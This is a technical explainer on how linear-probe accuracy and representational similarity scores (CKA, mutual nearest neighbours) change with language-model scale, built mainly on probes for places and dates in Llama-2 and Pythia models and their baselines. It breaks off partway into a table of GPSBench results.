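# How linear-probe accuracy and representational similarity change with model scale

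## What probes and similarity scores measure, and what a forecast needs from them

Each layer of a neural network computes a long list of numbers from the input. Researchers study these numbers mainly with linear probes and representational similarity scores. A linear probe is a small linear model trained to predict a fact about the input from the numbers, such as the latitude of a city whose name the network has just processed. A representational similarity score measures how much two networks agree on which pairs of inputs are alike. Larger language models tend to yield more accurate probes for many properties, and on some measures large models resemble one another more than small ones do.

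Forecasters of AI progress want new measures because benchmarks, the test sets on which developers compare models, now stop being useful within months. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full, the best score by a leading model rose from under 1 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). A measurement from inside the model might keep changing after test scores level off, but whether it can help with forecasting depends on what it measures.

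### Activations

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a chain of functions, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$, with one function per layer. The activations of $N$ inputs at a given layer form a matrix with $N$ rows and $D$ columns, one row per input and one column per neuron.

A language model's input is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own activation at every layer. An experimenter therefore has to choose a token as well as a layer. Experimenters usually choose the last token of a name or sentence, because most language models process text from left to right and only the last activation can reflect the whole string. The width $D$ grows with model size. In Llama-2, a family of open language models that Meta released in 2023, $D$ is 4,096 for the model with 7 billion parameters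 and 8,192 for the one with 70 billion.

### How a linear probe works

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a machine without changing it. For a property with a fixed set of classes, the paper's probe multiplies the activation $h_k$ of layer $k$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result into probabilities, $\text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$. Training the probe changes only $W$ and $b$, while the network stays frozen.

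When the property is a number, the probe is a regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, give a clean example of the whole procedure. They ran tens of thousands of names of places, people and events through each model, saved the activation of the last token at every layer, and split the names into a training set and a test set. On the training set they fitted a ridge regression, which picks the weights

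$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

$A$ holds the activations, one row per name, and $Y$ holds the true coordinates or dates. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second term penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of free weights could otherwise memorise much of its training set. They chose the penalty's strength $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means they fitted the probe on all the training names but one, predicted the one left out, and kept the $\lambda$ that did best over all such rounds. They scored the probe on the test names only after choosing $\lambda$.

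They repeated this for every layer. Probe quality rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, which is common. To compare linear with nonlinear probes, they used the layer at 60 per cent of the model's depth. Using a fixed relative depth is a sensible precaution when models differ in size. If an experimenter instead picks the best layer using the test set, deeper models have an advantage because they have more layers to pick from. The best of eighty noisy scores will usually beat the best of thirty-two even if nothing else differs.

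A linear probe is useful because a good score is evidence that a layer holds a property in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probe's error rate in naming the pictured object fell from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent at the last block of layers. The layers could not have added information about the input, because each one works only with what the previous layer passes on (the data-processing inequality of information theory). Instead, they rearranged the information already in the pixels into a form that the linear probe could use. A better score in a larger model therefore means that the larger model has made the property more accessible, but it does not show whether the model uses the property.

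### Scores, floors and ceilings

Regression probes usually come with an $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the mean $\bar{y}$ every time scores 0. On new items, a probe can do worse than the mean and score below 0. For classifiers, the usual score is accuracy, the share of items the probe classifies correctly.

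Neither a probe's accuracy nor a similarity score means much alone. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If 88 per cent of the items share one label, always guessing that label scores slightly higher. Researchers have used several baselines: the most frequent class, a probe on static word vectors (one fixed vector per word, whatever the context), and a probe on a randomised copy of the network. The randomised baseline can be surprisingly strong. When Alain and Bengio probed a small handwritten-digit network before any training, the test error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across its random layers.

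A probe can also score well by memorising labels. Belinkov describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels and trained the same probe on those. Random labels have no pattern to find, so any success on them is memorisation. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the scores on the real and random tasks selectivity, and this gap is the part of the score to credit to the activations. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and nonlinear ones low, which is a second reason to prefer linear probes.

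Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns these scattered baselines into one scale. The floor is the best score available from some restricted set of simple inputs, which the researcher declares in advance. The ceiling is the best score available from everything the model received. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

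Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on the largest Llama-2 model predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an $R^2$ of 0.911. Garg then trained predictors on only the spelling of the place names, as counts of runs of two to four characters, and they reached 0.61, about two thirds of the probe's score. The probe still improves on spelling alone, closing $(0.911 - 0.61)/(1 - 0.61)$, or 77 per cent, of the gap between 0.61 and a perfect score of 1.

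A probe's score also depends on the ceiling, the highest score the data allow. Garg trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to pool the results of several simulated studies, a task that requires an estimate of how much the studies' true effects differ. He probed for the studies' total precision, which depends on that estimate. When he moved to noisier data, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. In this artificial setting he could calculate the ceiling exactly, and it had dropped from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's share of the headroom between floor and ceiling therefore went from 78 to 82 per cent. The model was recovering about the same share of what could be recovered, and $R^2$ fell because the data had become less informative.

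Garg's paper is a single-author preprint. He cannot estimate the ceiling for published probes on language models and sets it to 1, so those shares are approximate. The floor also depends on the simple predictor used to set it. A better spelling-based predictor might score above 0.61, which would raise the floor and shrink the share.

A baseline computed from the input text is the same for every model on a given dataset, so subtracting it cannot create or reverse a trend across model sizes, though it changes how impressive the trend looks. A baseline from an untrained copy of the network can vary with the network's width, so it has to be measured separately for each model. That variation could in principle account for part of a trend.

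### Comparing two models

Comparing two networks' activations on the same inputs neuron by neuron doesn't work, because the order of neurons is arbitrary and the networks may have different widths. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) instead compares tables of similarities between inputs, one table per network. Entry $K_{ij}$ measures how similar inputs $i$ and $j$ are in that network, for instance by the dot product of their activations. With $n$ inputs, the table is $n \times n$ whatever the network's width, and it stays the same if the neurons are reordered or the whole activation space is rotated.

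Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does this for all pairs at once. Call the tables $K$ and $L$, and let $H$ be the matrix that subtracts the averages. Then

$$\text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}, \qquad \text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is large when pairs that are similar in one table are also similar in the other. The denominator removes the effect of overall size. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA geometrically as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, with each table treated as one long vector. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

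A similarity measure can fail on wide layers if it counts two networks as identical whenever some invertible linear map turns the activations of one into those of the other. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any such measure gives the same result for every full-rank representation once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. This would make it unusable for a study of scale, where widths run into the thousands. CKA avoids the problem, but it weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it, so a few dominant directions can determine the score.

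The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mutual kNN) discards most of the table. For each input $i$, list its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other inputs in model A, call the list $S_A(i)$, and do the same in model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_A(i) \cap S_B(i)|}{k}.$$

In a toy example with two models, six words as inputs and $k = 2$, each model's activation for a word is a single number.

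| Word | Activation in A | Activation in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 20 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 of 2 |
| dog | 1 | 24 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 of 2 |
| horse | 3 | 40 | dog, cat | bicycle, car | 0 of 2 |
| bicycle | 7 | 43 | car, horse | horse, car | 2 of 2 |
| car | 10 | 50 | bus, bicycle | bicycle, horse | 1 of 2 |
| bus | 12 | 70 | car, bicycle | car, bicycle | 2 of 2 |

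The shares are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0.5 and 1, and their average is 0.75. The two models' activations have quite different values, but this doesn't affect the score because only the order of distances counts. The models differ on the horse, which is grouped with the animals in model A and with things to ride in model B. Linear CKA on the same activations is 0.90 (with one neuron per model, it reduces to the squared correlation between the two columns). It is higher because the broad layout, with animals at one end and vehicles at the other, is nearly the same in both models, and a difference in one word's neighbours barely changes CKA.

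The similarity score of 0.75, like a probe score, needs to be compared with the score expected by chance. If model B's neighbours were drawn at random, each of A's neighbours would appear in B's list with probability $k/(n-1)$, which is 2 in 5, so the expected score is 0.4 rather than 0.

The choice between the two measures affects how strong the convergence looks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They tried CKA first, saw only a very weak trend towards alignment, and switched to comparing nearest neighbours. They reasonably argue that CKA also compares distances between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. They also describe a family of scores between the two measures, which becomes CKA when $k$, the number of neighbours, covers the whole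 dataset. The trend grows clearer as $k$ shrinks. It is therefore safer to say that models' representations become more alike in which things are close neighbours, since the evidence that their overall layouts become more alike is much weaker.

Klabunde and colleagues note that two models with a high similarity score can still give different outputs, because the measure may miss a difference that affects them, and that two models can give the same outputs from quite different activations. The only fairly secure inference is that two models' activations must differ at some layer if their outputs differ a lot and the final layer alone cannot explain the difference. Forecasting capability from similarity therefore needs separate evidence that the two are linked.

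### Scale and training loss

"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters (the adjustable weights), the number of training tokens, or training compute (the total arithmetic used in training). For a standard language model, compute grows roughly with the product of parameters and tokens. Training loss depends on all of these, and is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. Huh and colleagues plot their language models by 1 minus bits-per-byte. Bits-per-byte measures the loss per byte of text rather than per token, so models that split text into tokens differently can be compared.

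In most model families, the developer trains every size on much the same text with much the same recipe, so a model with ten times the parameters takes about ten times the compute to train, reaches a lower loss, and is usually wider and deeper. If a probe score rises from the smallest to the largest Llama-2 model, parameter count, compute, loss, width and depth have all changed too, and we can't tell from three such models which of them is responsible.

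Comparisons across model families help a little to separate the effect of parameter count from that of training data. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI built for this kind of study. The largest Pythia model they used has 6.9 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as the smallest Llama-2, but it was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion. The probes performed much better on Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the difference comes from the amount of training text, which seems likely, though the two families differ in other ways too. At the least, parameter count alone does not determine a probe score. Checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves partway through training, also help, because the parameter count stays the same while tokens increase and loss falls.

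### Four tests for a capability axis

A capability axis is a measured quantity used to forecast what future models can do. Training compute and average benchmark scores already serve as capability axes. Probe accuracy or representational similarity would have to pass four tests to be used as one.

1. The score changes smoothly with scale. Extrapolation needs a curve, and a curve needs more than a few points: three model sizes can show a direction but not a shape. The score must also have room left. An $R^2$ close to its ceiling has the same defect as a saturated benchmark.

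2. The score is free of artefacts of model size. A probe on the largest Llama-2 model has twice as many weights per coordinate as a probe on the smallest, and similarity scores can shift with width and depth for reasons that have nothing to do with content. Possible checks include untrained networks of the same shape, probes with the same small number of weights for every model, and null calibration, which rescales a similarity score against its values after a random shuffle of the input pairs.

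3. A trend from older models predicts newer ones. Held-out items do not test this. They show that a probe works on new inputs to the same model, whereas a forecaster needs held-out models: fit the trend on those that existed by some date, write down the prediction, and compare it with models that came out later, preferably larger ones with a different recipe.

4. The score adds information beyond loss, size and existing benchmark scores. Here the comparison is between two forecasts of the same capability, one from the standard quantities alone and one that also uses the new score, and the second must have the smaller error on models that neither forecast has used. A strong correlation with capability does not settle it, because loss correlates with capability as well and developers record it anyway. The informative cases are models with equal loss and unequal probe or similarity scores, and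 families in which everything moves together supply very few of them.

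## Places and dates in Llama-2 and Pythia models

The best-known evidence that larger language models represent places and dates more accurately comes from Gurnee and Tegmark. They trained ridge probes on every layer of three Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and six Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion). Several later studies reuse their data.

### Six datasets and the scores by size

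Three of the datasets consist of place names. The world set contains cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and excludes places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. The US set also includes counties, colleges and postal codes. The New York set comes from the city government's list of schools, churches, bridges and housing projects, and few people outside the city would recognise most of these places.

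The other three datasets cover things with dates: historical figures with their year of death, going back to 1000 BC; songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. Gurnee and Tegmark kept all works by the same creator together in either the training set or the test set, and did the same for buildings in the same New York complex. Otherwise, a probe could learn the location of one university building in training and use it to correctly place the building next door in the test.

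The table gives the linear probe's $R^2$ on test names at 60 per cent of each model's depth. The last three columns give Garg's spelling floor for each dataset and the share of the headroom above that floor that the probes on the smallest and largest models recover.

| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | Spelling floor | Share recovered, 7B | Share recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
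| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

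All six scores rise with each step in size. The gains vary widely, from 0.030 for world places to 0.182 for headlines, partly because the world-places probe started at 0.881 and had little room to improve.

The New York row needs the most care because many New York names contain a borough or a number, and spelling alone predicts location with an $R^2$ of 0.33 (95 per cent interval 0.29 to 0.37). The smallest model's probe does worse than that, and the largest model's probe falls inside the interval. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the largest model had its best relative performance on New York, and they suggested that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. Garg points out that the larger model may instead make better use of the clues in the names.

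The scores are reliable. Garg re-ran the New York probe on the smallest model and got 0.218, compared with the published 0.219. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden neurons never scored more than 0.02 above the linear one, and it scored almost 0.10 lower for headlines on the smallest model. Asking the model for the coordinates or the date before giving the name also made little difference.

Scores for headlines improved notably when Gurnee and Tegmark added a full stop to each headline and probed the activation of the full stop instead of the last word. A headline is a whole sentence, and its last word is an arbitrary place to look for its date. Some of the large rise in headline scores with model size could therefore reflect how much of the sentence a model has gathered at the last word, rather than how well it can date the event.

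### Smoothness with only three sizes

The simplest forecast is a straight line in the logarithm of the parameter count. For headlines, the scores were 0.564 at 7 billion parameters and 0.746 at 70 billion. On a log scale, 13 billion lies $\log(13/7)/\log(70/7) = 0.269$ of the way from 7 to 70 billion, so the line through those two scores predicts $0.564 + 0.269 \times (0.746 - 0.564) = 0.613$. The measured score at 13 billion was 0.645.

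That is interpolation, which is easier than forecasting. The last two columns of the next table show forecasts for the 70-billion-parameter model, made by extending the line through the results for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

| Dataset | 13B from 7B and 70B | 13B measured | 70B from 7B and 13B | 70B measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.889 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 0.911 |
| US places | 0.816 | 0.825 | 0.896 | 0.864 |
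| New York places | 0.257 | 0.237 | 0.286 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.798 | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films, books | 0.814 | 0.806 | 0.855 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.613 | 0.645 | 0.865 | 0.746 |

The interpolated values look good, with four of the six within 0.01, but the extrapolated ones look much worse. The forecast for headlines is 0.119 too high, when the whole rise from 7 to 70 billion parameters was only 0.182. The errors also go in different directions, and no single curve shape fits both headlines and New York. Headlines gained about 0.09 per doubling of parameters up to 13 billion and 0.04 per doubling after that, while New York's gain per doubling rose from 0.02 to 0.05.

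Some of this may be noise. The published scores have no error bars, but Garg's interval is about ±0.04 for the New York spelling predictor and about ±0.02 for headlines. The New York miss of 0.020 at 13 billion parameters is well within that range, but the headlines miss of 0.032 is outside it. Chance differences between two models tested on the same headlines should also be smaller than either interval suggests, because the hard headlines are mostly hard for both. So the slowdown for headlines is probably real for these three models, though each size is a single training run.

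Three measurements are also too few to determine the shape of the curve. The headlines results could also fit a curve in which the unexplained share, $1 - R^2$, shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in parameters. From 7 to 70 billion parameters, that share falls from 0.436 to 0.254, a factor of 0.58. At 13 billion, this curve predicts an $R^2$ of 0.623 and the straight line predicts 0.613, which are nearly impossible to tell apart. At 700 billion, they predict 0.852 and 0.928. The straight line must fail eventually, because it passes a perfect score at about 1.7 trillion parameters, but the three measurements don't show where it would start to fail.

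No score fell at 13 billion parameters. The results don't rule out a sudden jump between 13 and 70 billion. The New York score, for example, rose by 0.122 over that interval, which could have happened gradually or all at once.

### Llama-2, Pythia and the amount of training text

Pythia is better suited to showing how probe performance changes with model size, because its six sizes span a factor of more than forty. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes improved with size in Pythia too. But they published the Pythia results only as curves over layers, and they reported every later test for Llama-2 alone because the gap between the families was so large.

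The largest Pythia model and the smallest Llama-2 model are almost the same size but have very different scores, so a curve plotted against parameter count alone would fit at least one of them badly. Their layers are equally wide, so probe size can't explain the gap. The main known difference is the amount of training text, which was 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 trillion for Llama-2.

Exact scores are available for one Pythia model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) probed the 2.8-billion-parameter model on the same names and obtained 0.74 for world coordinates and 0.70 for year of death. For the smallest Llama-2 model, it obtained 0.87 and 0.78, each within 0.01 of the published values. The Llama-2 model used about 17 times as much training compute, estimated as parameters times tokens, and its coordinate score was 0.13 higher. Within Llama-2, going from 7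 to 70 billion parameters multiplies compute by ten but raises the coordinate score by only 0.03.

Both rises could come from a single curve in compute that flattens as it nears its ceiling. They could also come from two separate curves, with Llama-2 on the higher one because its developers chose better text or a better recipe. We can't tell which from these models, because all the models within a family were trained on the same number of tokens. The number differs only between the families, which also differ in their choice of text and tokenization. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the amount of text explains the gap, but the only support for this here is a single comparison between two recipes.

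### Larger probes on wider models

Some of the rise in accuracy with model size could come from the probe, which has twice as many weights on the largest Llama-2 model as on the smallest. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe on only the $k$ largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. This cut the number of weights by a factor of between a hundred and a thousand. As $k$ grew, the rank correlation between predicted and true values rose quickly, while $R^2$ rose more slowly. A few strong directions are thus enough to roughly order places from south to north, but the probe needs many more weights to turn that order into degrees. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as a sign that space and time are prominent in the activations and that the extra weights mostly convert units.

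Barenholtz's version of the check is easier to use because he gives numbers. Reducing the smallest Llama-2 model from 4,096 dimensions to 300 lowered $R^2$ from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude, from 0.88 to 0.87 for longitude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for year of death. Making the probe almost fourteen times smaller therefore lowered $R^2$ by at most 0.02, so doubling its size should add less than that. Probe size can't explain much of the 0.182 gained on headlines, unless headlines behave very differently from places, but it might explain a noticeable part of the 0.030 gained on world places. Running the check on the two larger Llama-2 models would settle how much probe size contributes, but Barenholtz did not do this.

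### Countries, states and years left out of training

In an ordinary split, the training and test names come from the same countries, so a probe trained on Lyon and Marseille might be tested on Toulouse. Gurnee and Tegmark explain why this could mislead. Suppose the activations contain no coordinates, only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A linear probe can predict latitude by giving the feature for France a weight of 46, the feature for Kenya a weight of 0, and so on. It then puts every place in the middle of its country and scores well, but it learned the geometry from the training labels.

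To test for this, they left out one country at a time, trained the probe on the rest, and tested it on the missing country. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They scored the probe by proximity error, which for each name is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to that name's true position than its own prediction is. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

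| Dataset | What they left out | Ordinary split: 7B, 13B, 70B | Left out: 7B, 13B, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | a country | 0.071, 0.068, 0.071 | 0.170, 0.156, 0.164 |
| US places | a state | 0.144, 0.144, 0.121 | 0.192, 0.189, 0.188 |
| New York places | a borough | 0.331, 0.319, 0.262 | 0.473, 0.470, 0.433 |
| Historical figures | a century | 0.129, 0.121, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.126, 0.119 |
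| Songs, films, books | a decade | 0.147, 0.141, 0.105 | 0.158, 0.152, 0.122 |
| Headlines | a year | 0.258, 0.223, 0.182 | 0.264, 0.235, 0.200 |

For countries left out of the probe's training data, the proximity error more than doubles but stays far below chance. Model size makes almost no difference to this error for world places in any test. In the ordinary split, it is 0.071 for both the smallest and the largest model, although $R^2$ rises from 0.881 to 0.911. The contrast between the rising $R^2$ and the nearly constant error on unseen countries therefore comes at least partly from the choice of measure, and does not by itself show that larger models improve only on familiar countries.

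The result is clearer for US states. On new places in states the probe was trained on, the error falls from 0.144 to 0.121 with the larger model. On places in left-out states, it falls only from 0.192 to 0.188.

The results for dates differ from those for places. For headlines, the error on left-out years falls from 0.264 to 0.200, which is most of the improvement seen in the ordinary split. This is probably because the years just before and after almost every left-out year are in the training set, and news from 2015 shares people and disputes with news from 2014 and 2016. A left-out country also has neighbours, but its language, institutions and place names may not resemble theirs. The test on years is therefore easier, and its good result is weaker evidence of a general timeline than it looks.

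When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions for left-out countries, the countries were mostly in the right direction from one another but in the wrong place on the map. They called this weak evidence that the models represent space and that the probe memorises the conversion into latitude and longitude. They conceded that features for regions larger than a country could produce the same pattern.

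Another test left out a whole type of place or item, such as natural landmarks, to check whether one direction in the activations works for all types. The error on left-out types fell with model size from 0.262 to 0.203 for US places, but barely changed for world places (0.151 to 0.147).

### How far word associations go

Barenholtz asked how much of the score he could get without running a language model. He used three standard sets of static word vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, each with 300 numbers per word. A static word vector is a compressed record of the words that tend to occur near a given word in a large body of text. He represented each name by the average of the vectors for its words and fitted ridge regressions to the same places and historical figures with the same split.

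The three reached an $R^2$ of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 on places, and 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57 on year of death. Location can be predicted this way because places in the same region are written about with similar words. Place names further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while those further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities. A probe can combine many such indirect clues to estimate longitude.

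*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) found that the language models of the time encoded little more geography than Word2Vec, although the larger models in one class did better than the smaller ones. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the largest model in that study had only 345 million parameters. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the geometry of representations from simple statistics of which words occur together. Historical time forms a curved line and maps form curved sheets in word vectors, text-embedding models and large language models. The proofs cover only word vectors, but experiments extend the predictions to larger models.

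Even the smallest Llama-2 model scores well above these vectors, with 0.88 on places and 0.79 on year of death. The vectors do no better than Garg's spelling predictors, which reached 0.61 and 0.60. Spelling and word associations draw on different information, so a baseline that combined them would probably beat both. Llama-2's lead comes from processing the name. When Barenholtz averaged the model's input vectors over the tokens of each name, before any layer had acted on them, he got 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the static vectors.

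### Country and century make up most of the score

To find out what Llama-2's lead consists of, Barenholtz built a predictor that receives the true country of each place and answers with the average coordinates of that country's training places. Its $R^2$ was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than the largest Llama-2 model. A similar predictor that receives the century of death reached 1.00 to two decimal places. The dates span almost 3,000 years, so guessing the middle of the right century barely lowers $R^2$, whether someone died in 1820 or 1880.

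A probe can therefore reach a high $R^2$ on these datasets even if the representation encodes only the country or century. Barenholtz measured finer detail by subtracting each country's average from the predictions and from the true values, then correlating the remainders. For the smallest Llama-2 model, the correlation within countries was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.20 and 0.12 for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no representation had a correlation above 0.12. When he replaced every Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removes all detail within countries, $R^2$ for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

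The rise from 0.881 to 0.911 across the Llama-2 sizes could then come mostly from assigning fewer places to the wrong country. This is a guess, since Barenholtz tested only the smallest of the three models, but it would fit the flat error on left-out countries. If so, the trend would forecast better factual recall, which ordinary quiz questions can measure directly.

One of Barenholtz's own results suggests that the activations hold more detail than this account allows. He removed everything from the activations that a linear map could predict from the country label, and trained a new probe on the rest. Its overall $R^2$ was about zero, as expected, but it ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama-2, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the ordinary probe. The ordinary probe mostly fits differences between countries, because nearly all the squared error lies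 there, and misses finer detail in the activations. Removing the part that GloVe vectors could account for lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the activations contain some geography within countries that simple word associations don't supply, and the standard $R^2$ barely reflects it.

The size of the gap between two models depends heavily on which geographic differences the probe is trained to predict, which also matters when measuring a scale trend. On the ordinary probe, Llama-2's correlation for latitude within countries is almost twice Pythia's. With the country information removed, the correlations are 0.55 for Llama-2 and 0.47 for Pythia.

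### Vectors for entities instead of words

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish places that share a name. The United States has 31 counties called Washington, and the average of "Washington" and "County" is the same for all of them. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, fitted to the words around links to that article and to the articles it is linked with. These vectors exist for 89 per cent of the places and 63 per cent of the historical figures, and the comparison below covers only those names. Where a cell has two values, they are for latitude and longitude.

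| Representation | Places, $R^2$ | Correlation within countries | Median error, km | Year of death, $R^2$ | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.07, 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61, 0.66 | 0.13, 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.25, 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.21, 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
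| Llama-2, 7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors match Pythia's $R^2$ on coordinates, and their $R^2$ on year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. They have only 300 dimensions and involve no processing of the name. Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy alone can't distinguish a model of the world from a good record of what appears near each name in text. That seems right for the $R^2$ values he analysed.

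The median errors are the best evidence that Llama-2 captures something important that the entity vectors miss. Half of Llama-2's predictions fall within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors. Pythia has the same $R^2$ as the entity vectors but half their median error. This is possible because $R^2$ depends on squared error, which gives most weight to the largest errors. A model that is usually close but occasionally on the wrong continent can therefore score the same as one that is moderately wrong everywhere. A map drawn from the entity vectors is recognisable but blurred. For a forecaster who wanted one number from these probes, the median error would probably be a better choice than $R^2$.

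The entity vectors also have an advantage, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Each vector already represents a specific place, whereas a language model has to work out from the name alone which place it refers to. The vectors were trained on Wikipedia, and Gurnee and Tegmark took the place names from a database built on Wikipedia. The places that have an entity vector are also easier for Llama-2, whose scores drop from about 0.9 on those places to about 0.7 on places without one.

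Tests on whole left-out regions do not much favour either the language models or the static vectors. Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, and every representation did worse than guessing the average, with an $R^2$ for latitude of −0.22 for Llama-2 and −0.03 for the entity vectors. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was over 150 degrees. A linear probe trained without far western longitudes is unlikely to predict them, so this test may be too harsh to be informative. When he left out long stretches of history instead, Llama-2 reached an $R^2$ of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while GloVe, Word2Vec and the entity vectors all fell below zero. The scores are low, but here the language models recover an ordering in time that the static vectors lack.

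The comparison leaves out causal evidence, which a static vector can't provide because it offers nothing to intervene on. In the smallest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose activity tracks dates. When they fixed one of these neurons at different values, the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, film or book changed. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses release dates and US places from the same datasets to find curved surfaces in that model's activations, then steers the model's behaviour along them. These experiments provide evidence on whether a model uses its map, but both used a 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't test whether larger models use their maps more.

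### Newer models and finer maps

Studies of newer models mostly change the task or the measure, so their scores are hard to place on the same curve. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) probed an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model with the world places and predicted positions on a three-dimensional globe. The average error, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles (about 860 km). But he had first dropped about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model named the wrong country for them. If wrong countries cause most of the large errors, as Barenholtz's analysis implies, dropping those places removed much of the difference between weak and strong models.

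*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) finds signs of the same structure in voyage-3-large, a recent model that turns texts into vectors for search. Treating longitude as a circle gives a correlation of 0.93 with the true values. The result covers one more model but doesn't show how this structure changes with model size.

The property of dates that a probe reads best may change with model size. *The Other Mind* (2025) probed Llama-3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters for three ways of measuring the distance between two years. The models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mainly encoded a logarithmic distance. In the models with 8 and 70 billion, distance measured from a reference year became about as readable as logarithmic distance in the final layers. In the Qwen2.5 family, by contrast, the plain logarithmic distance faded in the last layers.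 A forecaster who tracked only one of these distances could see its score level off or fall while the model improved on another.

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) provides some support for a steady trend in geography. It reports that geographic knowledge is detectable even in tiny models and grows consistently with model size. It also finds that larger models do not overcome the geographic bias of their training data, which fits the view that the training text accounts for much of the limit on what models learn about geography.

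Behavioural tests show how uneven the improvement is across levels of detail. *GPSBench* (2026) measures whether models can link coordinates to places. The scores for the Qwen3 family, in per cent correct, were:

| Qwen3 size | Country | Province | City |
|---|---|---|---|
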